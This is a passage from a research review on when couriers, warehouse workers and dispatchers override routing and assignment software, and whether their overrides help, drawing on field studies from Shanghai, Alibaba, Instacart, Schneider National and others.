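There are several reasons to doubt that the typical courier's choice of sequence makes the route 50% longer than it needs to be, as the first row implies when read literally.

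The couriers may have been following a different plan, such as the shortest route by distance, so the 54% is a comparison with a benchmark and does not measure the harm from overriding.

The scoring is also circular, so a different order could hardly score better. The 6.2% of routes that matched or beat the optimum include those where the courier drove the optimal route. A courier could beat the optimum only because the study predicted the optimal route's time once, at the start, but updated its predictions for the driven route during the day. So the 6.2% doesn't estimate how often couriers knew a better route.

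The predicted times are also too low for short hops. Each hop's actual time runs from one delivery to the next, so it includes finding the door and waiting for the customer. For hops under 100 metres, the typical actual time was more than seven times the predicted one, and the average actual time was 12 minutes. The predictions thus leave out much of the work in dense areas, which inflates the percentage by which driven routes exceed optimal ones. For example, if the optimal route has a predicted time of 10 minutes and the driven route 15, the excess is 50%. Adding 60 minutes at customers' doors to both routes makes the times 70 and 75 minutes, an excess of 7%.

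When Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul kept only the routes without such hops, the median excess fell from 54% to 24%. Part of the drop occurred because short routes made up 87% of the remaining routes, compared with 54% of the full sample. But the excess also fell among short routes, from 29% to 19%, and among long ones, from 80% to 52%.

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul conclude that an effective reaction to traffic cannot explain the couriers' deviations. They argue that if couriers were avoiding jams, a high route ratio would go with a low time ratio. But the two ratios were uncorrelated, and most routes took longer than predicted.

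A courier who avoids the worst of a jam can still be late. Suppose the planned route has a predicted time of 60 minutes but would take 120 because of an accident. The courier chooses a route with a predicted time of 80 minutes and finishes in 100, saving 20 minutes. The route ratio (the chosen route's predicted time divided by the planned route's) is 1.33, and the time ratio (the actual time divided by the chosen route's predicted time) is 1.25. These ratios make it look as if the courier chose a worse route and then completed it slowly, because neither includes the time the planned route would actually have taken.

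The prediction method also makes couriers look slow. The study divides distance by predicted speed, which underestimates the average time even when the average speed is right. For example, if one courier covers a kilometre at 2 km/h, including a wait at the door, and another covers a kilometre at 10 km/h, they take 30 and 6 minutes, an average of 18. Their average speed of 6 km/h implies only 10 minutes. Some of the 51% by which actual times exceeded predictions must come from this calculation, and more data of the same kind would not remove the error. *On-Time Last-Mile Delivery*, which studied how to assign orders to drivers, similarly found that a large sample does not necessarily make up for a wrong description of how drivers choose their routes.

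Finally, the data contain nothing about customers' needs or the parcels, so a longer drive that avoids a return trip counts only as a loss.

These objections least affect the finding that couriers prefer nearby stops, because it describes what couriers do and doesn't depend on estimates of how efficient their choices are. It also held when the researchers computed the shortest route by distance instead of time, and when they removed routes with very short hops. The finding that departures from the plan are less efficient on longer routes is fairly solid too. In Shanghai, this could be partly because the solver has more chances to exploit prediction errors when it has more stops to arrange. But Li and Phillips found the same pattern with straight-line distances, which don't depend on traffic predictions.

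The 54% is not a usable estimate of lost time. Other comparisons with a computed optimum give smaller gaps. According to *When to Match*, Liu and co-authors found in 2021 that drivers' travel time was on average 3.8 minutes, or 21%, longer than the optimal tour. The gap on the Amazon routes was 12.9%. These figures come from different cities and methods, and they too leave out anything drivers gained by taking a different route.

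### What local experience is worth

Even if couriers often choose inefficient sequences, they may know useful things that the software does not. Mao, Ming and colleagues (2019), in *Faster Deliveries and Smarter Order Assignments for an On-Demand Meal Delivery Platform*, estimated the value of such knowledge using 40,786 meal orders that 161 new drivers delivered in Hangzhou, China, in July and August 2015. They measured how early or late each meal arrived compared with the time the customer expected it.

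A driver counted as having local knowledge of an address if he had already delivered within the same 200-by-200-metre area. Orders delivered with local knowledge arrived 3.33 minutes earlier than comparable orders without it. Orders also arrived 0.17 minutes earlier for each additional day since the driver's first delivery, or 5.1 minutes earlier over 30 days. The comparison adjusts for distance, congestion, waiting time at the restaurant and the driver's other orders. For scale, each additional order a driver was carrying when a new order came in delayed the new order by 8.7 minutes.

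Part of the apparent benefit of experience may come from turnover. If slow drivers quit after a few weeks, those who remain will look faster even if nobody has learned anything. The model cannot fully separate this effect from learning because it does not compare each driver with his own earlier performance. Turnover is less of a problem for the estimate for local knowledge, because the model compares drivers with the same number of days on the job. Still, a driver who has covered more of the city in that time may simply be a faster driver.

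Mao and colleagues did not measure whether drivers left the planned route, so their results do not show that experienced drivers make good decisions when they override the plan. A driver who knows a neighbourhood may save three minutes by finding the right entrance or lift while still visiting customers in the planned order.

The Shanghai data show a similar pattern. Couriers with more than 11 days of experience chose sequences that were a median of 54% above the optimum, compared with 55% for newer couriers. They exceeded the predicted time for their chosen route by 48%, compared with 72% for newer couriers. The two groups therefore differed more in how fast they completed a route than in the sequence they chose, although newer couriers also chose more of the very bad sequences.

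This comparison is rough because experience was probably counted only from the start of the six-month sample. The longest experience recorded is about as long as the sample itself. If so, a courier with ten years in the job would count as new for the first 11 days. If some of the "new" couriers were veterans, the true effect of experience on both the choice of sequence and speed could be larger than measured.

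### Failed deliveries that never took place

Drivers can also use what they know for their own benefit. Arora, Choudhary and Kireyev (2025), in *Don’t Fake It If You Can’t Make It*, studied a large Indian delivery firm whose drivers could choose their route and sequence but had to attempt every parcel every day. Some drivers recorded a false reason for not delivering a parcel, such as "customer unavailable", without going to the address. The firm detects such entries by comparing them with the driver's location and phone records.

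The study covers 852 drivers over six months in 2019, and 98.3% of them made at least one fake entry. These entries affected a small share of parcels. Arora and colleagues put the share at 1.77%, although their average of 2.7 fake entries per driver per day, out of 63 parcels, implies about 4%.

The drivers' pay was mostly fixed, so they gained little money, but they saved themselves effort, such as a long trip for a handful of parcels. The firm allowed an honest entry, "not attempted", but managers reprimanded drivers for unattempted parcels in front of their colleagues at the end of the day, while a fake entry might go unnoticed. Arora and colleagues conclude from interviews and earlier research that drivers faked entries for parcels that they expected to deliver easily the next day and whose recipients were unlikely to complain.

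A driver may have private information that can improve a route, such as knowing when a customer will be home. If he knows the customer will be home tomorrow, he could use that to avoid a wasted trip, or to hide that he never made one. Fake entries did more damage when drivers knew the area well.

Arora and colleagues found that each additional fake entry reduced the next day's successful deliveries by 0.625, or 1.6% of the average of 39. Successful first attempts fell by 0.68, or 1.86%. But deliveries of parcels with an earlier fake entry rose by 0.12. Drivers seem to have focused on clearing those parcels before anyone noticed, and so delivered fewer new ones.

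These estimates depend on the method. A simple comparison, even with controls for workload and other conditions, found no effect of one day's fake entries on the next day's deliveries. Arora and colleagues argue that this comparison is misleading, because drivers who are good at choosing which parcels to fake are also good at delivering. They therefore used an instrumental variable, which affects the next day's deliveries only by changing how many entries a driver fakes. Their instrument was the number of fake entries by co-workers at the same delivery centre over the preceding week. When co-workers faked more, a driver faked less, perhaps because they feared closer scrutiny.

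The drivers worked in separate areas, so a co-worker's fake entry did not directly add to anyone else's load. But a manager who responded to a bad week by pushing everyone harder could affect both fake entries and deliveries. The study controls for differences between centres in each week, which reduces this problem but doesn't account for changes within a week. The evidence that drivers faked entries is therefore stronger than the estimate of how much each fake entry hurt the next day's deliveries.

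Arora and colleagues also reject the idea that drivers used fake entries to cope with too much work, partly because the next-day loss was similar when workloads were high. But that loss doesn't show why a driver made a fake entry. Fake entries were more common when the work was more complex and the workload varied more, and one driver described days of 10 to 11 hours without time to rest. At the end of such a day, leaving a parcel for the morning may be a reasonable choice. But if the driver has to falsely record the customer as absent, the firm doesn't learn that the route was too long.

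## When do warehouse pickers and packers depart from instructions, and does it help?

Warehouse workers seem to depart from computed instructions much less often than delivery crews do. In studies that counted departures, packers changed about one package in 17, and pickers changed the order of about one collection tour in 20. Most of these departures appear to lose time. In the best experiment, however, the firm saved time by changing the instruction rather than making workers obey it.

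The low rates make sense because warehouse workers have less private information than drivers. The software has a record of each item's location, and pickers don't arrive to find a customer out. But workers can still see things that may be missing from the product data or route plan, such as that a coat squashes flat or that three colleagues are blocking the aisle.

### Taking a larger box

*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies packing at the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Software tells packers which items to put in which box, and in what order. It tries to fill as much of each box as possible. Packers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by using a larger box.

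Sun and colleagues propose two reasons why packers depart from the software's instructions. In an information deviation, the packer has information the software lacks and so has a better solution. In a complexity deviation, the packer is unwilling or unable to follow the instructions exactly, or uses the freedom not to.

Suppose the software prescribes a small box for a kettle and four jars. If the items don't fit because the kettle is two centimetres taller than listed in the product data, a packer who switches to a larger box makes an information deviation. The same switch is a complexity deviation if the data are correct and the items do fit, but only with the kettle on its side and a jar under the spout, though the warehouse would record both switches the same way.

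A switch to a smaller box is easier to interpret. The software was designed to find a tight fit, so a packer who gets everything into a smaller box has improved on its choice by the same measure, probably by knowing something about the items.

Sun and colleagues report that deviations increase packing time on average, but the effect may depend on when the packer switches to a larger box. A packer who sees at once that the items won't fit in the recommended box avoids a failed attempt, while one who tries it first and then starts again spends time on both attempts.

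Selection bias probably accounts for some of the extra time too. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020) gives large orders and oddly shaped items as examples of packages for which workers might not follow the instructions. Such packages are slow to pack in any box, so some of the delay would remain even if nobody switched boxes.

### Prescribing the larger box in advance

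Sun and colleagues used machine learning to predict which packages packers would move to a larger box. They then changed the algorithm to prescribe a larger box from the start for "targeted packages", those with a high predicted chance of being moved.

The researchers then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. The trial covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks in August and September 2018, according to a summary of the same paper by Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022). They compared targeted packages under one algorithm with those under the other, so both groups included awkward orders.

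For targeted packages, the new algorithm reduced the rate of switching to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The summary by Van Mieghem and colleagues gives slightly different switching rates, 30.1% and 24.5%, but nearly the same reduction.

Alibaba thus saved time by accepting its packers' judgment. The old algorithm's tight boxes worked well for saving space, but its objective left out packers' time, which the firm also pays for.

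Under the old algorithm, packers used the prescribed box size or a smaller one for about 70% of the targeted packages. If the new algorithm enlarged the box for all the targeted packages, most of the larger boxes went to orders that packers would have fitted into the smaller one. Van Mieghem and colleagues note that larger boxes cost more in materials and are worse for the environment.

Whether to concede depends on how likely a switch is. Let *p* be the chance that the packer would switch, *m* the extra cost of the larger box, and *d* the cost of the time a switch wastes. Prescribing the small box costs an extra *m* + *d* whenever the packer switches, while prescribing the large box always costs an extra *m*. The larger box is the cheaper instruction if

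*p* × (*m* + *d*) > *m*, or *p* > *m* ÷ (*m* + *d*)

If the larger box costs two cents more and switching to it wastes six cents of the packer's time, the firm should recommend the larger box when the chance of a switch is above 25%. This assumes that the packer accepts the larger box and packs it no faster than the small one.

The second assumption probably doesn't hold. The new algorithm prevented 5.7 switches per 100 targeted packages and saved 4.5% of packing time. If the whole saving came from the prevented switches, each would have saved about 79% of the time it takes to pack an average targeted package (4.5 ÷ 5.7). That is possible if switching meant emptying one box and filling another, but it is more likely that the roomier boxes also sped up work on packages that nobody would have switched.

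Miller reports that the algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year, because the savings from fewer delays exceed any extra spending on boxes. That figure is a projection, but the reduction in packing time was measured in an experiment.

The trial does not show whether the packers were right to switch, because Alibaba let them switch under both algorithms and varied only the instruction, whereas Zalando blocked its managers' overrides at random. If the packers had kept trying to use the small boxes, they might have been even faster, or much slower. They still chose a larger box for nearly a quarter of the targeted packages. These remaining switches are hard to explain, since a tight prescription cannot have been the packers' only reason for switching.

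The two kinds of deviation also need different fixes. If packers reject a box because it is tiresome to fill, a larger box solves the problem. If they reject it because the product data are wrong, predicting when they will switch boxes only works around an error that someone could correct.

Researchers often attribute departures from software's advice to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms even when they perform well. *Management Science*'s *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* lists the work by Sun and colleagues among the ways to reduce it. The term fits the packers only loosely, because they may fully trust that the software's arrangement will fit and still not want to spend a minute turning a kettle around. Warehouse workers also don't always object to algorithms. The UCLA Anderson Review describes an experiment in which Alibaba workers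 who believed that an algorithm set their workload were 15.6% more productive than those who believed a manager did, and thought the arrangement fairer. The experiment had only 50 participants, and higher productivity doesn't necessarily mean that workers followed instructions more closely.

### Pickers who change the order

An order picker walks through the warehouse collecting the items customers have ordered. Software usually sets the sequence of shelves to visit, so the job resembles a delivery route on a small scale.

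Early evidence on whether pickers follow that sequence came from surveys of people in warehouses. In *Maverick picking*, Glock, Grosse and colleagues (2017) used surveys to study why pickers modify their prescribed work and found that the effects on efficiency were mainly negative, although some could be positive. Surveys are good at uncovering reasons that scanners don't record, but they measure people's impressions of the time lost.

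Leroy (2025), in *Understanding variations in the order picking process*, examined more than two years of records from a warehouse with over 500 pickers. The pickers changed the prescribed sequence in almost 5% of tours, far less often than the soft-drink crews that Li and Phillips studied.

Pickers were seldom much faster than expected but often much slower. Because they changed the sequence so rarely, most of those delays must have had other causes. A manager who sees a late tour therefore shouldn't assume that the picker ignored the route.

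In *Empirical analysis of factors contributing to deviations from routing guidelines* (2025), Leroy, Caris and colleagues looked for circumstances that make pickers more likely to change their route. They analysed 2,448,000 picks with a mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates the odds of a deviation while allowing for differences between groups in the data, such as individual pickers. The odds varied with workload, the number of picks already completed, congestion and aisle layout.

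Congestion is a good reason to deviate. A picker who finds an aisle blocked can wait, or can collect something else and come back. Coming back adds distance, and Leroy and colleagues warn that deviations could significantly reduce route efficiency, but the picker may still finish sooner than by waiting. Distance alone is therefore a poor measure of whether deviating helped, as it was for the soft-drink crews.

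The link with workload is harder to interpret, because a busy picker may be tired, hurried or trying to meet a target. Some workers are not trying to improve the plan. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on two years of ethnographic research to describe the "games" Amazon warehouse workers use to cope with, and sometimes trick, an algorithmic management system of targets and tracking. A picker who collected the easy items first to raise an hourly count would look the same in the records as one who was avoiding a crowded aisle.

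### Should the route be optimal or easy to follow?

If pickers sometimes ignore the shortest route, a warehouse might do better with a route that is slightly longer but easier to follow. For example, pickers could walk the full length of every aisle that contains an item on the list. Researchers have tested this idea mainly in simulations that model the pickers as well.

Elbert, Franzke and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of human behavior on the efficiency of routing policies*, used an exploratory case study to learn how pickers perceive their routes and a simulation to estimate how much efficiency is lost when they deviate. In the simulation, optimal routing kept its advantage over simpler rules even when pickers deviated. The researchers chose the deviation probabilities themselves, so the simulation estimates the effects of different deviation rates, not how often real pickers deviate.

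Nine years later, De Lombaert, Leroy and colleagues (2026) challenged that conclusion with a more detailed simulation in *When practice catches up with planning*. They paired each simple rule with a storage arrangement that suited it, as a sensible manager would, and found that the rules were then viable alternatives to optimal routing. They also cite earlier research that found such rules demand less mental effort from pickers.

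A small calculation suggests that the storage arrangement matters more here than the deviations. Suppose the optimal route is 200 metres long and the simple one 210, and pickers change 5% of the optimal routes but never a simple one. Each change would have to add 200 metres to the optimal route, doubling its length, to cancel its advantage. At the deviation rate in Leroy's warehouse, the case for simple routes therefore depends on their being nearly as short as the optimal ones, or on the effort they spare the picker.

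Mobile robots now assist pickers in many warehouses, which makes a picker's deviation harder to evaluate because it may delay someone else. *Picking the best bot* (Ghorashi Khalilabadi, Roy and de Koster, 2025) compares policies for this kind of work, including a "swarm" policy under which pickers switch between robots instead of staying with one. Under such a policy, a picker who changes the sequence may keep a robot waiting, and the robot then reaches the next picker late. Comparing individual pickers would miss that delay, so a trial would have to randomize whole shifts or areas of the warehouse.

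### Does route advice make pickers faster?

So far the evidence on pickers concerns people who leave a prescribed route. Another way to measure the route's value is to offer it to some workers and not others.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration in Gig Work* (Knight, Mitrofanov and Netessine, 2026) reports an experiment at Instacart, an American grocery delivery platform whose gig workers, called shoppers, collect customers' orders in ordinary supermarkets. The experiment covered nearly 6,000 shoppers in about 160 stores, according to INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026). A random group received a "wayfinding" tool, which showed product locations on a map and could suggest a route through the store. Shoppers with access to the tool picked 3.29% faster, and their refund rate was 3.83% lower.

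The average hides a sharp difference. Knight and colleagues measured experience as the number of shopping trips a person had made in the same store before the experiment. Among shoppers with less experience than the median, access to the tool made a trip 23 seconds slower. Among the rest, it made a trip about 134 seconds faster. Their statistical model also separates simple trips from complex ones, which involve more product categories:

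change in picking time on a simple trip = 23.0 − 0.66 × previous trips

change in picking time on a complex trip = 21.7 − 1.10 × previous trips

By these estimates, the tool began to save time after about 35 trips for simple orders and about 20 for complex ones.

Experienced shoppers may have gained more from the map because reading it and following directions takes time, and someone who already knows the store may need only a glance. Knight, one of the researchers and an employee of Instacart's parent company, suggests in the INFORMS release that experienced workers know when to trust the tool and when to rely on their own judgment. That is plausible, but the experiment randomized access to the tool, not experience, so shoppers who have made many trips may be people who would get more out of any tool.

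Skill had a different effect from experience. Knight and colleagues grouped shoppers by past performance and found that the tool cut picking time by about 3.3% for the weaker group and 2.0% for the stronger one. Weaker shoppers who know the store therefore seem to benefit most from the tool.

These figures measure the effect of having the tool available, not of following its route. Shoppers had to calibrate their phones before each trip to use routing, and some didn't. Among shoppers who had the tool, a trip with routing on took 92.6 seconds less than a comparable trip by the same person with it off. But shoppers chose when to switch it on. If they did so mainly in unfamiliar stores, this comparison understates the time routing saves.

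To get around that problem, Knight and colleagues used technical glitches as an instrumental variable. A glitch on one trip made a shopper slightly less likely to switch routing on for the next, for reasons that may be unrelated to the next order. With this method, they estimated that routing saved 137 seconds.

The larger estimate, 137 seconds, is fragile because it is calculated from a small difference. A glitch lowered the chance of using the feature by only 1.7 percentage points, so the estimate implies that trips after a glitch were 2.3 seconds slower on average (137 × 0.017). If a poor phone connection slowed the shopper by one second in some other way, that second would account for 59 of the 137. Knight and colleagues acknowledge this risk and treat the figure as suggestive.

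*The Impact of AI Technology on the Productivity of Gig Economy Workers* (2023), an earlier draft by the same three researchers, found that the tool reduced refunds but slowed picking, because consulting the route took time. In the published study, the tool speeds up picking on average but still slows less experienced shoppers, who rely on it most. The reduction in refunds is the safer finding because it appears in both versions. A worker who ignores route advice to save time may be making a reasonable choice, particularly in the first few weeks.

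Guidance may also affect whether workers learn enough to do without it. *AI and Worker Learning* (2024) reports a randomized experiment on the same platform in which shoppers with AI tools picked faster but may have learned less from repeating the task. When they lost the tools, their productivity dropped at first, and then they learned faster than before. If this holds elsewhere, a firm that wants pickers to recognize bad routes should sometimes have them work without guidance.

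### Letting pickers choose their next order

Pickers also have information about themselves that the software lacks. Software that assigns orders at random may send a short person to the top shelves, or someone afraid of heights up a lift. *Comparative study on the effects of granting more decision autonomy* tested a system that let pickers choose their next order from a small set. The software still selected the set, so pickers could use what they knew without overriding anything.

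Eighteen pickers in a working warehouse volunteered for the three-week trial, and the researchers ran a second test in a laboratory. Measures of well-being such as perceived autonomy and job satisfaction improved significantly in both, and productivity remained stable. But a trial with 18 volunteers may be too small to detect a productivity change of 3% or 4%, which is about the gain from the new software at Alibaba and Instacart.

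## When do dispatchers overrule recommended assignments, and does it help?

A dispatcher who overrules a recommended driver changes which drivers are left for every other load, whereas a picker who reorders a tour mostly affects that tour. Dispatchers often overrule the software. At one American trucking company, planners accepted only 60% of the recommended drivers. Dispatchers can have information that the software lacks, but the most direct field study concluded that following the software more often would still have improved results.

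### Matching drivers to loads

In truckload trucking, a customer hires a whole truck to move one load. Powell, in *Real-time dispatching for truckload motor carriers*, compares the work to running taxis. A customer calls about a load, and if the carrier accepts it, the dispatcher chooses which driver to send. Software treats this choice as an assignment problem. It gives every possible pair of driver and load a cost, then looks for the set of pairs with the lowest total cost in which no driver has two loads at once and no load has two drivers.

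Unlike a van driver, who leaves with a complete list of stops, a dispatcher works from a list of loads that is never complete. Customers add and cancel orders, trucks break down, and drivers run out of legal working hours. Each assignment also affects later ones, because it changes where the driver ends up. Powell (2020), in *Sequential Decision Analytics for the Truckload Industry*, a white paper for the software company Optimal Dynamics, gives the example of a Texas-based driver in St. Louis who could take a load to Boston. A "myopic" optimizer, which counts only today's costs, ignores how far the driver will then be from home and whether there will be a load going back.

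More elaborate software adds an estimate of what the driver will be worth at the destination:

value of an assignment = profit on this load + estimated value of having this driver at the destination

Suppose the Boston load earns $900 and a load to Dallas earns $700. If the company can expect to make another $100 from having the driver in Boston but $400 from having him in Dallas, the Boston load is worth $1,000 in total and the Dallas load $1,100. An experienced dispatcher might choose Dallas without any formula. A myopic optimizer would score that choice as a $200 loss because it counts only what the current load earns.

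### Incomplete data, useful advice

Powell, Marar and colleagues (2002), in *Implementing real-time optimization models*, studied a trucking company that gave its dispatchers a model that recommended drivers for loads in real time. They compared six months of the dispatchers' decisions with the model's recommendations, and knew of no earlier comparison of this kind.

The biggest difficulty was that the model lacked information. Computers can process far more data than dispatchers can, but dispatchers are good at questioning the data and adding facts from memory. A dispatcher may know that a driver has a wedding to attend on Saturday, or that a customer's loading dock always runs two hours late. Some relevant facts are easier to store. Powell's *Motivating applications* describes a 1990s dispatch model for Burlington Motor Carriers that included each driver's home base, truck type and hours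 of service.

Yet Powell and colleagues also concluded that the company could have improved its results significantly if dispatchers had used the model more, although they already used it a good deal. Both findings can be true because information the model lacks justifies only some overrides. Suppose dispatchers reject 30 of every 100 recommendations. In ten cases they know something the model doesn't, and each rejection saves $120. In the other 20 they are following a habit, and each rejection costs $90. The rejections save $1,200 and cost $1,800, so the company would gain $600 if dispatchers followed every recommendation, and $1,800 if they rejected only the first ten.

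The evidence for a gain is weaker than the evidence from randomized trials such as Zalando's, because estimating the gain means using data that Powell and colleagues describe as incomplete to calculate what the rejected assignments would have cost. Each assignment also changes where the fleet is for the next one, so adding up the savings from individual assignments cannot show exactly how the company would have done after six months of following the model. Powell and colleagues were also assessing their own project, although their paper concentrates on its difficulties.

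### Accepting the trailer but not the driver

Schneider National, a large American carrier, has published figures on how often its planners follow such software. *Dispatch Optimization in Bulk Tanker Transport Operations* (Gifford, Opicka and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for the division that carries chemicals and fuels, which has about 1,000 drivers, 1,600 tanker trailers and 350 new orders a day. Each order needs a tanker whose previous contents are compatible with the new load, and a place to wash the tanker. About 60% of orders pass from one driver to another at least once.

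The software solves the whole problem again about every ten minutes. Between runs, around 10% of the order information typically changes, as does a similar share of the information on driver and tanker availability. These changes affect about 20% of the recommended trailer routes and 10% of the driver schedules.

Planners followed 75% of the trailer recommendations but only 60% of the driver recommendations. Schneider was aiming for 80% to 90%. Many planners had doubted the project from the start because they thought their work depended on intuition and "tribal" knowledge.

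Planners may have followed the driver recommendations less often than the tanker recommendations because there is more to know about a person than about a tanker. Ignoring them may also cost less. Gifford and colleagues write that the direct cost of a move is usually almost the same whichever driver does it. A planner who swaps two drivers so that one can get home may add little to the cost, so 60% adherence does not by itself show waste. Some departures may not strictly be overrides, since a breakdown can make a recommendation impossible to follow.

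The software helps planners judge what an override will cost by displaying a "reduced cost" for options outside the recommended plan. This figure estimates how much the total cost would rise if the planner insisted on that option. If the reduced cost of using another driver is $15, the planner can decide whether getting someone home for the weekend is worth that much. At $400, the planner needs a better reason. But the estimate comes from the same data as the plan, so it can be badly wrong when the planner's reason for overriding is a fact missing from those data.

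Schneider's planners are unlikely to improve on the plan by searching harder. The final assignment is within 0.17% of the best one possible with the options included in the search, and including more options in a sample of real cases did not improve the result. A planner who finds a much better assignment is therefore probably using a fact or a priority that the model leaves out.

Schneider credits the system with saving more than $4 million a year, and 13 planners now handle more orders than 16 did before, even though planners still departed from many of the recommendations. These before-and-after comparisons don't show whether the overrides helped, because over the same period the company also merged the jobs of trailer planner and driver planner and built a database of which chemicals can follow which in a tanker. Five of the six authors worked for Schneider. Their conclusion that only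 10% of dispatch planning requires human judgment is better read as a goal, since the adherence rates they report imply that planners departed from 25% to 40% of recommendations.

### Why part of an optimal plan can be worse than a simple one

Raising adherence from 60% to 80% would still leave many recommendations unused. An optimizer normally picks the plan that would work best if people followed all of it, but a different plan may work better if they follow only part.

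Suppose a company has three drivers and two loads to collect. The table shows how many empty miles each driver would cover to reach each load.

| | Load 1 | Load 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 10 | 50 |
| Driver B | 20 | 70 |
| Driver C | 90 | 90 |

The optimal plan sends A to load 2 and B to load 1, for a total of 70 miles. A "greedy" rule picks the shortest trip first, then the shortest one that remains. It sends A to load 1 and B to load 2, for a total of 80 miles.

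Under the optimal plan, A drives 40 miles further than under the greedy rule so that B can drive 50 miles less. The extra 40 miles are worth driving only if B also goes. If A sets off first and the dispatcher then refuses to send B, who is due home, driver C has to take whichever load is left.

| | Dispatcher accepts both assignments | Dispatcher refuses to send B |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal plan | 70 miles | 140 miles |
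| Greedy rule | 80 miles | 100 miles |

If *p* is the chance that the dispatcher refuses to send B, the average is 70 + 70*p* miles for the optimal plan and 80 + 20*p* for the greedy rule, so the greedy rule does better once *p* is above 20%. That threshold depends on the distances chosen here, but Schneider's planners turned down recommended drivers at twice that rate.

The same refusal adds 70 miles to the optimal plan but only 20 to the greedy one. The distance an override seems to add therefore depends partly on how fragile the plan was, and a dispatcher with a good reason to send B home could be blamed for all 70 miles.

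If something changes before A leaves, the software can solve the problem again. It would then send A to load 1 and C to load 2, for 100 miles, the same as under the greedy rule. The damage comes from acting on half of the plan before anyone has settled the other half. A company could avoid some of it by asking the dispatcher about B before A sets off.

Powell, Towns and Marar (2000), in *On the Value of Optimal Myopic Solutions for Dynamic Routing and Scheduling*, compared optimal myopic plans with greedier ones in a simulation of truckload dispatch, where customer demand and travel times varied and users rejected some recommendations. When uncertainty was relatively high, the optimal plans did only slightly better than the greedy ones. One suboptimal method did better than the optimal plans under a wide range of conditions.

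The ordinary greedy plans still came out slightly behind, so these results do not mean that any simple rule will do. They also do not isolate the effect of overrides, because a late truck or a cancelled order can break up a plan too. A newer simulation suggests that the choice of rule matters a great deal. In *Reward-Density Heuristic for Dynamic Multi-Vehicle Routing* (2026), ranking jobs by the ratio of reward to cost gave nearly optimal revenue, while methods that used only reward or only travel time did worse. The paper's explanation is that a vehicle sent to one job is no longer free for others, and the ratio partly accounts for that loss.

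In Elbert and colleagues' simulation of warehouse routes, by contrast, optimal routing kept its advantage even when pickers deviated. One likely reason is that a picker who deviates still collects every item on the list, whereas when a dispatcher refuses to send a driver, someone else has to take the load.

### Shop schedules, new freight software and ambulances

Recent field evidence on people who assign work is thin, and little of it measures whether their overrides helped. Much of the news about freight dispatch comes from vendors. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking describes a BeyondTrucks product that lets a planner enter a new constraint, such as that a driver can't leave their home state, and run the optimization again. The planner then corrects the data instead of overruling the recommendation. In the example above, entering B's plans before A left would have prevented the loss.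 But the description comes from the vendor and isn't evidence that planners get better results with the product.

Shop managers face a similar task when software schedules their staff. In the first chapter of *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (2024), Kwon, Ananth Raman and Jorge Tamayo examine how managers can raise productivity by overriding a tool that forecasts demand and proposes schedules. Some overrides can help even if the average override does not.

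Another chapter of the dissertation suggests one way they could. Kwon and Raman argue that schedules which change from week to week may match staffing to demand more closely, but can also make employees late or absent more often. A manager who keeps a cashier on her usual Tuesday shift may therefore make the schedule fit the forecast less closely and still have a better-staffed shop. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity* describes an experiment at the clothing chain Gap in which steadier schedules raised store productivity by 5.1%. The experiment tested schedules, not overrides, but it shows that a tool could miss a substantial benefit if its objective function included only the match with demand.

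People who assign staff often complain that software lacks this sort of detail. A researcher who studies how firms match jobs to employees says in SMU's *Human Decision-Making is a Rich Source of Business Analytics* (2017) that the people doing the matching may know things the rules leave out. Amazon warehouse managers who ignored staffing recommendations gave a similar reason, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*.

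Ambulance dispatchers have less time to explain what they know. For *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026) observed the two-person team that decides when to send specialist critical care crews to emergencies in Wales. The team watches a list of nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day and sends a crew to about 15 of them. Most of the communication the researchers recorded was between the two team members, who often gave each other unprompted updates that software reading only the call list would miss.

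Wilson and colleagues did their study before anyone had built such an algorithm for the team, so there were no overrides to evaluate. They found three main decision steps before a dispatch and concluded that software could help most at the first. They also cite a 2021 study by Blomberg and co-authors, in which an algorithm with impressive test results did not improve dispatchers' decisions in a working emergency service. An accurate recommendation can fail to help because dispatchers reject it, because it comes too late, or because it repeats what they have already worked out. In the last two cases, following recommendations more often would not improve the result.

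## What separates helpful overrides from harmful ones?

An override is most likely to help when the worker has relevant information that the software lacks. Workers also override plans because they want to save effort, pursue a goal the software doesn't account for, or keep working the way they or their colleagues always have, or because they distrust the software. These overrides can help too, but they often benefit only the worker and sometimes benefit no one.

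Suppose a driver skips the next stop on the screen and goes to a later one. Any of these causes could explain it:

| Cause | Why the driver skips the stop | Who usually gains |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | The shop is shut until noon | The firm, and often the driver |
| Effort | The parcel is heavy and the building has no lift | The driver, and the firm if the effort would also have cost it time |
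| Different objective | The driver wants to finish near home | The driver |
| Distrust | The software chose a bad route last week | Nobody, unless the same error is likely to recur |
| Habit or imitation | Everyone at the depot goes the other way round | Nobody, unless the custom reflects a fact the software lacks |

Sun and colleagues described information deviations among packers, which correspond to private information, and complexity deviations, which correspond to effort. Work records seldom show why a worker deviated from the plan, and a driver may have several reasons at once. The most useful studies are therefore those whose setting rules out some of the possible reasons.

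### Adding only what the software lacks

Suppose the software estimates that a trip will take 30 minutes and the worker expects 50. On day one, the worker knows about a road closure that the software has missed, and the trip takes 50. On day two, there is no closure, the worker is wrong, and the trip takes 30. A worker who gives both estimates equal weight predicts 40 minutes each time.

| | Day one: known closure | Day two: no closure |
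|---|---|---|
| Software's estimate | 30 | 30 |
| Worker's estimate | 50 | 50 |
| Actual time | 50 | 30 |
| Equal weighting | 40, wrong by 10 | 40, wrong by 10 |
| Software plus private information | 30 + 20 = 50, correct | 30 + 0 = 30, correct |

Choosing a different fixed weight doesn't help, because any weight between the two estimates gives errors that add up to 20 minutes over the two days. For example, if the worker moves 80% of the way towards their own estimate, the prediction is 46 minutes, which is wrong by 4 minutes on day one and by 16 on day two.

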